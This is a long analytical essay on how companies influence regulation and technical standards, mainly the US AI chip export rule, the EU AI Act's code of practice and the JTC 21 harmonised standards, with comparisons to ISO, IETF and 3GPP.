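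Skipping the comment period is most valuable to a company that wants delay. In July 2025 EPA used an interim final rule to postpone deadlines for oil and gas producers to cut methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA had no good cause to skip comments. In December, before the court had ruled on that argument, EPA issued a final version that took account of comments, and the court dismissed the case as moot. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026) describes a similar ruling in July 2026 about steel plants. The judges said they could offer no meaningful relief once a proper final rule existed. By then the companies had already had months of extra time that the court could not take back.

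An exemption can give a company the same benefit as a rule change. In March 2025 the EPA invited up to 532 industrial sites to seek presidential exemptions of up to two years from air pollution controls.

Rules issued without comment do not always help industry, because companies also lose their chance to object. The public can still push back afterwards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025), the Department of Energy received more than 70,000 responses to four rules that weakened protections against discrimination, then withdrew one and delayed the other three.

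### The worldwide rule on AI chips

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on worldwide exports of advanced AI chips. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept chips from countries such as China and limited how many most other countries could buy. Export control law exempts such rules from the normal comment process and from most court review. The department therefore issued the chip rule as an interim final rule, and comments were due on 15 May, the same day companies had to start complying.

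Companies had learned of the plan before publication, and the software company Oracle and several trade associations criticized it in early January. On the day the rule was released, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, complained that officials had drafted it "in secret". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House on 31 January. Microsoft asked the new administration to loosen the limits in February, and at the end of April Huang publicly called for a revision. The AI developer Anthropic, however, supported the rule.

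On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Nvidia had asked for this, and its contact with the president is on record, but there is no proof that the contact led to the decision. The new administration was reversing many of its predecessor's policies, and Republican senators had asked it to withdraw the rule. Gulf states wanted chips, and Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting investment deals on the day of the announcement.

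Nvidia's other dealings with the administration show that access does not guarantee success, and that the timing of a meeting alone cannot establish influence. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China under earlier limits, and the company announced a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July Huang met Trump again, and within days Nvidia said that the government would grant the licences.

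Guidance and individual decisions replaced the rule. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the Commerce Department published guidance warning companies about Chinese-made Huawei chips and about buyers who might pass American chips on to China. The government negotiated chip sales with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case.

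Licensing decisions involve few officials and no comment period, and one decision can be worth billions to a single company. If Huang's meetings had raised Nvidia's chance of avoiding the $5.5 billion charge by even one percentage point, they would have been worth $55 million to the company. But a licence is easy to withdraw, so *d* may be low.

### Europe's code of practice

European officials gave AI companies a formal role in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act requires developers of such models to document them and respect copyright, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code explains how to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but until technical standards are ready, a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law.

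The European Commission's AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. All participants could send written feedback, but model developers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said this was because they were the ones who would have to follow the code.

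The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over which to pursue.

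In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The Commission has defended the code as the work of independent experts with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. This defense answers the charge that companies wrote the code, but it does not address the complaint that they had more opportunity to persuade the experts who wrote it.

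The unequal access is well documented, but its effect on the text is not. The chairs had a legal reason to drop discrimination from the compulsory list, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A better test of influence would match each developer's workshop requests to changes in the next draft, as studies of written comments do.

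## European AI standards and who writes them

The code of practice applies only to general-purpose models. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Legislators wrote these duties in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

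JTC 21, a joint committee that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021, writes the European AI standards. When the Commission accepts one of these standards, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must find another way to prove compliance. The AI Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so most of these systems will go on sale without an outside inspector looking for gaps between the standard and the law.

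### From "acceptable" risk to a checklist

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to find and reduce its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act does not define an acceptable level. Suppose a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, and the company has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Whether the company may sell the software depends on what "acceptable" means in practice, which several groups decide in turn.

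| Step | What happens to the risk duty | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislators require "acceptable" risk | The European Parliament and national governments |
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on risk management | The Commission, after consulting interest groups |
| Drafting | A JTC 21 working group writes the standard by consensus | The experts in the group |
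| Enquiry and vote | National standards bodies gather public comments and vote | JTC 21, in response to the comments |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against the Act | JTC 21, if the Commission turns the standard down |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference and the presumption begins | Nobody, although the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the reference |

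The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The presumption applies only to the extent that a standard covers a requirement, a limit that the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* restates from the Act. If the recruitment company follows a risk management standard, it still has to show that its training data are good enough.

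Working Group 2 of JTC 21 drafts the risk management standard. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that represents smaller firms. Experts in a working group represent themselves and their employers, not a country. Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in the work for years, says in *Bias baked in*, an investigation of JTC 21 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and make it the starting point for everyone else. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to spend to comply.

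Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, had already written AI standards when work on the European ones began. Agreements with these bodies give international texts priority in Europe where those texts meet European legal and market needs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. The organization could identify an editor for seven of the international texts, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

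ISO's AI standards also define risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO's definition, the recruitment company could have weighed the harm to rejected women against its own commercial opportunities. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition at ISO until it came up in JTC 21.

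The dispute was most intense over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The same expert said that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard required by Article 17 of the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. Other experts objected, partly because 42001 deals with an organisation's processes while the Act regulates products. The group eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable as it stood.

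Companies had a finished text in ISO/IEC 42001, an editor and many supporters in the room, but they did not get the whole text adopted. They may still have got much of it adopted. Both 42001 and the European standard that replaced it are now finished, so comparing them clause by clause would be a better measure of influence than counting the companies that took part.

Even a standard that uses the Act's definition of risk may not settle how much risk is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to prescribe a process instead of an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A process standard might require the recruitment company to measure the gap between men and women, try to narrow it and record why it judged the rest acceptable. The company could do all of this and still reject more qualified women than qualified men.

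The Commission's assessment criteria do not resolve this. Under them, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to do both for a word like "acceptable", because a committee interprets the law if it sets a maximum gap and leaves the choice to each company if it doesn't.

### How to get a seat

Most experts reach JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. A company pays the body's membership fee, joins its AI committee and asks for a place in the national delegation. The fee is trivial for a multinational, but staff time costs much more. Four experts who each cost €250,000 a year and spent a third of their time on the work would cost a company €1 million over three years. The salary and hours are guesses, but on these figures a strong presence on the committee would cost a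 small fraction of what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in one primary.

A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. This gives it more voices in the working groups, where the convenor judges whether there is consensus, and a say in several of the national committees that later vote. One expert with long experience of AI standards recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to give very similar opinions, and then learning that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments on behalf of one company. Nobody can check these recollections against minutes, but they come from people who did not all work for the same side.

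It is harder to tell whose interests consultants serve, because participants at a JTC 21 meeting learn a speaker's name and country, but consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent. Deloitte and EY each have several people on the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources believed that large corporations pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the corporations have no office. That may happen, but consultants also have a good reason to attend without a client, because firms that know a standard early can sell advice on complying with it.

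EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting to four groups representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can argue in working groups but have no vote on the finished drafts. The EU pays them a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in all industries, of which the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, described following the AI work and gathering members' feedback as a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

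Money and patience matter more because so few people do the work. A national AI committee may have more than a hundred members on paper, but an officer on one such committee estimated that about twenty follow the work and at most five write. One well-prepared full-time expert can therefore have a large effect on the text, whoever employs them. Groups with little money can also benefit from this, as Small Business Standards' convenorship and ETUC's leadership of a task group on inclusiveness show.

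Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position the national committee agreed on, but the head can choose how hard to press it. One JTC 21 expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, just before the EU adopted the Act, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission said that national bodies choose the venues in turn and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting gives a company goodwill and some informal conversations, but there is no evidence that either meeting changed a draft.

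### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore built its own list, published in January 2025, which identified 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had described in posts as members, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages.

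| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list, but large AI companies were only a small part of that. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one, for a total of at least 11 people, or 8%. Huawei had four. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and most of those firms had one person each. These firms don't all want the same standard as Microsoft, since some buy AI systems from others and one, DEKRA, makes its money by testing and certifying products.

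The method depends on people advertising their membership. Consultants have more reason to do this, because mentioning JTC 21 on a profile brings them clients, while a civil servant or an engineer at a large company gains little. The list therefore probably overstates the consultants' share, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise more than others. The list may also include people who had stopped attending, and the researchers could not confirm every claim.

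The list is also incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, companies and consultancies would have between 39% and 68% of the seats, depending on who the other 57 were. The count is therefore good evidence that business is a large part of the committee, but weak evidence that it is a majority.

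No official breakdown of the committee's experts by affiliation is public. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials acknowledged that industry was still the majority but had no figures. In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login.

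The same committee could produce both counts, despite their apparent contradiction. Much depends on how the consultants are classified. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list described themselves as independent, and the 29 others were not company staff, then 62% of that list would also fall outside industry. The number of people who answered the questionnaire would matter too. Publishing the totals, without names, would show whether either explanation is right.

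Several national committees do publish their membership lists, which are more useful than LinkedIn profiles because national bodies cast the votes. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in European work, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the list included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

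### What the Commission can refuse

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that its knowledge is necessary, since standards are highly technical and companies will use them. It also says that it follows the drafting closely and decides at the end whether a standard confers a presumption of conformity.

The need for industry's knowledge is hard to dispute, and it explains why the Commission rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21. But a rule could require people to disclose their interests without excluding anyone, so that a consultant would have to name a client but could still explain how to test a model.

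Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn the experts when a draft is likely to be refused, but they do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission plans to use its own staff for the final review as well. For earlier laws it relied on consultants from EY, which has people on JTC 21.

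The Commission can refuse a standard, as the ruling on 42001 shows, but this power has two weaknesses. First, the Commission checks only whether a standard agrees with the Act, and accepts that it may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. If five readings of "acceptable" would all be compatible with the Act, officials have no ground for refusing the one that suits companies best. An expert in the working group can still argue for any of them, and so influence which one is chosen.

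Timing also weakens the Commission's power to refuse a standard. A refusal leaves companies without one, and officials have more reason to accept an imperfect text as a legal deadline approaches. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead, which also carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It would have more leverage during the drafting if it credibly threatened to write its own rules, but it chose not to.

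### Two court rulings and an inquiry

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish dispute over building stone. It held that harmonised standards, which private committees write, are part of EU law, so the Court can interpret them. One reason was that the Commission requests each standard, monitors the work in detail and checks the result before publishing a reference to it. The ruling thus gives the Commission a duty to supervise the committees but does not require them to be balanced.

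The other ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerns public access to standards. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court held that people's need to know what the law requires of them overrode those interests. The Commission therefore has to release harmonised standards that have become part of EU law.

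In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The group had already asked the Commission for some of these, and the Commission replied that its department did not hold them. A handful of officials can log in to the CEN-CENELEC platform where the committee keeps its files, but the Commission maintains that the documents belong to the standards bodies.

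Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry in September 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK) and asked, among other questions, how the Commission could reconcile *James Elliott* with its January 2025 statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and explained that the earlier statement referred to the technical content. This is a modest result for a complaint, but it commits the Commission to a responsibility it had seemed to deny.

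The Commission argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants because a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, interprets the ruling more narrowly, saying that the Court ruled on finished standards and took no position on whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and participant lists. Nobody has yet brought that question to the Court.

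Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made suggestions that the Commission is free to decline.

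Maladministration is a failure by an EU institution to do its job properly. The Ombudsman's finding is good evidence that officials take their review seriously, which weakens the claim that they simply approve what companies send them. It does not show who shaped the drafts before the review, because the inquiry was about the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about influence. Once the risk management standard carries a presumption of conformity, the public will be able to read how it treats "acceptable" risk. Without the earlier drafts and the minutes, they won't be able to tell whether a company or a trade union proposed the wording, or whether everyone agreed on it in the first meeting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which JTC 21 presents as one of its main efforts at openness, tells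 readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body. The German body, DIN (2026), sold the draft quality management standard at prices starting from €149.80.

### Six late drafts

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. By that autumn the committee had finished none of them. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes:

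- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments.
- The public enquiry would go ahead as usual, but if the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows it.

The boards consulted the four EU-funded groups and promised to keep the process open. They did not name the six drafts or the members of the drafting group in their announcement.

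The change reduces the number of people who can affect the wording. Under the normal procedure, an expert who dislikes a clause can hold out in the working group, and a national body can get it changed between the enquiry and the vote. Under the faster one, if the vote is dropped, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that spots a loophole during the enquiry may have to live with it until the revision. The only way to stop it sooner is to persuade enough national bodies to oppose the whole draft, or to persuade the Commission to refuse it.

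This makes a place in the drafting group worth more than an ordinary seat. Members must already be active, which probably favours employers who can pay for years of work, although the most committed people from ETUC or the consumer group ANEC would also qualify. Whether the decision made JTC 21 easier for companies to influence depends on who got those places, and CEN and CENELEC could show this by publishing the names.

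The quality management standard was further along and had its enquiry that autumn. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it became the first published standard in support of the Act. ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Companies and their opponents had fought over the text for more than a year. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard now carries a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

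That presumption does not cover Article 9. The standard on risk management was still unpublished when EN 18286 came out, as were those on the Act's other high-risk requirements, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The October 2025 decision set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for having them available, and the Commission would then have to assess each one before it had any legal effect.

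### The postponement

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with no standards ready, the Commission proposed to postpone them. It argued that companies could not reasonably prepare without standards and guidance, and wanted the duties to start once these were available, or on a fixed final date if they never were. In its reply to the Ombudsman a few months later, it said that it was concerned about the delay in the standards and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

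The legislators agreed to postpone the duties but set fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun. Duties for uses such as hiring and education now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products, such as toys, that other EU safety laws cover start in August 2028.

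Fixed dates were a better choice than the Commission's proposal. If the start of a law depends on a committee finishing its work, members who dislike the law have a reason to work slowly. With a fixed date, a company that stalls risks having to comply without a standard.

The missing standards were a problem, particularly for small firms that cannot afford lawyers to work out what "acceptable" means, but they did not make postponement unavoidable. The Act's duties do not depend on the presumption of conformity, and the Commission could have issued common specifications or earlier guidance. Legislators chose to delay, so people such as the rejected job applicants must wait 16 months longer for protection.

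### Did companies want the delay?

Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies deliberately slowed JTC 21 down to keep the work at ISO, where they face fewer opponents. The suspicion is reasonable, because the fight over 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and companies benefit from every month the duties do not apply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, openly asked the Commission for a two-year pause.

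But the 42001 dispute is poor evidence of a plan to cause delay. The companies were asking JTC 21 to adopt an existing text, and the committee would have finished sooner if the critics had agreed. It lost the year because the two sides disagreed about the content, and on the evidence available the critics were right to hold out. The companies may still have welcomed the delay as a by-product, since they stood to gain either a convenient standard or more time.

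The committee also had plenty of innocent reasons to be slow. No harmonised standard had dealt with fundamental rights before, and the experts began work on a request that predated the final Act. Writing by consensus takes time, and after a review in February 2025 the Commission sent the experts back to fix problems of scope and detail. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average. JTC 21 published EN 18286 a little over three years after the first request, which is quick by comparison. The legislators' timetable was unrealistic from the start, and the committee would have missed it even without any action by companies.

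The drafting record would provide better evidence. If companies wanted delay for its own sake, they should have delayed uncontroversial standards too, by raising late objections or failing to deliver promised text. If delay was a by-product, it should be concentrated in the subjects where people disagreed about substance. The minutes would probably show which happened, but they are confidential. For now, the more likely explanation is that nobody planned the delay, but companies used it well. They could argue in Brussels for a postponement by pointing to a visible gap in the standards, whoever had caused it.

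In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for standard-setting that would cut the average time to four years, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Stalling would be less rewarding because the Commission could more easily issue its own text. The EU now recognises three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms institute ETSI, and the proposal would let others contribute. That could help large companies if they dominate those other organisations. The Commission had kept ETSI out of the work on the AI Act, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

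## What committee seats buy: evidence from other standards bodies

Concern about who sits on a standards committee assumes that companies with more seats get more of what they want. JTC 21's records are too closed to test this assumption, but other standards bodies have published enough about their meetings, drafts and votes for researchers to try.

### How three bodies reach agreement

ISO and IEC develop international standards through national standards bodies. Experts draft a text by consensus, then each country gets one vote, however many experts it sent. A company that wants a country's vote has to win over that country's national committee. Groups outside this system can apply to join as liaisons, but ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) explains that they must apply to each committee separately, need its approval and get no vote.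 Less than 1% of ISO's recorded participants represent consumer interests.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols the internet runs on, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and propose text. The group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. A steering group of about twenty veterans then reviews the result.

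The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, admits companies as members. Its *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024) tell each group to seek consensus first. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

| | ISO and IEC | IETF | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts sent by national bodies | Any individual | Representatives of member companies |
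| How a text passes | Consensus, then a vote by country | Rough consensus | Consensus, or 71% of votes |
| What a bigger team adds | More voices, and seats on several national committees | More voices on the list | More voices, and up to 16 votes |

A large company can hold several 3GPP memberships through its subsidiaries, so the rules now cap each corporate group at 16 votes. These votes rarely settle technical questions. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists more than 130 ballots for chairs and vice-chairs between March 2021 and May 2025, and fewer than 20 on anything else. Companies have good reason to care who becomes chair, because the chair has to choose which of the many contributions to prioritise, according to RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents*.

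### Microsoft's document format

The best-known attempt to win an ISO vote by filling committee seats involved Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft Word and Excel. OpenDocument, a rival format supported by IBM and Sun Microsystems, had become an ISO standard in 2006, and some governments were considering buying only software that used it. Microsoft took its own format to Ecma, an industry standards group, where two Microsoft employees chaired the committee. Ecma approved the format in December 2006, with only IBM voting against, and sent the 6,000-page text to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval.

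Several national committees then gained new members. Norway's grew from six or seven people to 30. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee sent a memo asking two business partners to join the committee and vote yes in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft said the employee had broken company policy, and it reported the memo to the Swedish standards institute. The institute cancelled its vote, which had been 80% in favour, because one company had voted more than once. Critics also accused Microsoft's allies of packing the Swiss committee, though Swiss rules allowed this. Opponents joined late too, including Deutsche Telekom in Germany, which reportedly arrived too late to vote. IBM lobbied national bodies around the world to reject the format.

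Approval needed two things, and the first ballot, which closed in September 2007, narrowly missed one and clearly missed the other.

| | Required | September 2007 | April 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| No votes among all countries voting | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Seventeen of the 32 participating members that voted were in favor. Eight of those 17, including Azerbaijan, Côte d'Ivoire and Jamaica, submitted no comments on the 6,000-page text. They may have trusted Ecma, but a committee is probably easy to persuade if none of its members can check the text.

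The countries had sent 1,027 comments, and Ecma proposed 873 changes in response. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed about a fifth of the changes and settled the rest on a voting form. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider. The Czech Republic switched to yes, while India stayed at no. Most of Norway's enlarged committee still wanted to vote no, but the managers of the national standards body overruled them and switched the vote to yes. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

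Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the standard's approval. The heads of ISO and IEC advised their management boards to stop processing the appeals, saying the project had followed the rules. The boards let the standard go ahead, and it came out in November 2008. The High Court in London rejected a complaint about Britain's yes vote, finding no arguable breach of procedure. Germany's DIN also saw no serious breach, but concluded that the fast-track rules needed changing. Sweden changed its rules so that members must take part in a committee's work before they can vote.

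These reviews examined whether people had followed the rules, and recruiting allies to a committee mostly did follow them. It is much less clear whether the recruits changed the outcome. In Sweden they produced a vote that didn't count, and in Norway they never gave Microsoft a majority. Some countries may have switched because the revised text was better. But only 24 of the 32 participating members voted yes the second time, and if three of them had voted no, the format would have failed again. A company can win a vote like this by winning over a few national committees, some of which have only half a dozen active members.

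### Do the companies with the most seats win?

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli tried to measure success directly in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) by surveying companies in the United States and Europe about international standards. In product standards, the field of ISO and IEC, American companies more often learned about proposals late and paid more to adapt to the result. Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that most European countries have one national standards body that passes information both ways, whereas American standard-setting is split among hundreds of competing organisations. In financial reporting standards, which a different private body writes, the Americans had the advantage.

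If this is right, a large budget doesn't help a company much when it hears about a draft too late. But the survey recorded managers' impressions, and managers may blame the process when their technical case was weak. It also didn't count seats, so it can't show how much an extra seat helps.

*Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) used 3GPP's records to compare member companies and found that those whose proposals succeeded also belonged to more outside industry consortia, after allowing for size, patents and private alliances. In a consortium, a few companies can agree on a proposal and trade concessions before the other members of 3GPP see it, so smaller companies face a polished text that already has supporters. Leiponen warned that a comparison at one point in time can't show causation. Companies may be invited to more consortia because they are successful. *Competing through cooperation*,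 a later study that followed companies over time, found that consortium membership increased companies' contributions to new specifications. Companies that had become central to the committees could then also shape the outcome by requesting changes to existing work.

Most 3GPP members in the 2005 study weren't trying to influence anything. They probably attended to learn what the leading companies were planning. This makes a headcount of any committee, including JTC 21, weaker evidence of influence, because many members may be there to listen.

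Counting contributions is not a much better way to measure influence. Huawei submitted the most to the 5G standards, ahead of Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Qualcomm (2022) objects that a working group often "notes" a document while adopting the idea in it, so the number of approved papers is a poor guide to who shaped the result. Qualcomm would gain from a different way of counting, but its description of the process is fair.

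Chairs may be a better guide than either count. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, assembled 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF and examined who became a working group chair. The five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) supplied 25% of attendees and 45% of chairs at 3GPP in 2014–2017.

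Most of that gap reflected experience. Chairs had attended about twice as many meetings as other participants and held more patents. Across 110 appointments at 3GPP, working for a top-five company made no detectable difference among people with similar records whose employers were similarly active in standards. Across 585 appointments at the IETF, people from the top five still had about twice the odds of being appointed as comparable people from the next 15 companies. So large companies had the clearer advantage at the IETF, which anyone can join. Unlike the IETF, 3GPP has explicit rules for balance, such as limits on how many of a group's leaders can come from one company.

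The 3GPP result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can gain the experience that wins elections by paying an engineer to attend for ten years. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of experience from that of talent. The company loses that experience if the engineer changes jobs, though. The study also shows only who becomes chair, not whether chairs favour their employers. Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre behind it.

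### When everyone has something to lose

A committee seat matters less when well-prepared rivals hold the other seats. The IETF produced standards more slowly between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from the standards.

IETF groups publish standards and also "nonstandards", such as advice on implementation, through the same process. Companies have much more reason to fight over standards, so if commercial stakes cause delay, they should slow only the standards. Simcoe's 2010 draft of the article covers 2,601 proposals and measures commercial interest by the share of email domains on each group's list that belonged to companies or network providers, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with a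 nonstandard. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the decade, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard.

Companies chose which groups to join, so the groups that attracted them may also have had harder problems to solve. The comparison with nonstandards removes much of this difficulty, but not all of it, because a disputed standard sometimes ends up as a nonstandard. Simcoe tested for that and found, if anything, a larger effect. The study measures only time, so it doesn't show who won or whether a slow standard was a good compromise or a bad one.

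The delay itself adds modestly to a company's costs. Standards took about two years on average, so eight more months would raise the cost of staffing a group by less than half. Rivals probably raise the cost of a successful standard more by reducing the chance of success than by causing delay. Delay also affects academic and non-profit authors, whose standards took three to six months longer, perhaps because they had fewer concessions to offer.

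### Three checks, and whether AI standards have them

These cases suggest that a company with many seats may still fail because rivals oppose it, outsiders can see what it is doing, or users can ignore the result. These conditions only partly apply to SC 42, ISO and IEC's AI committee.

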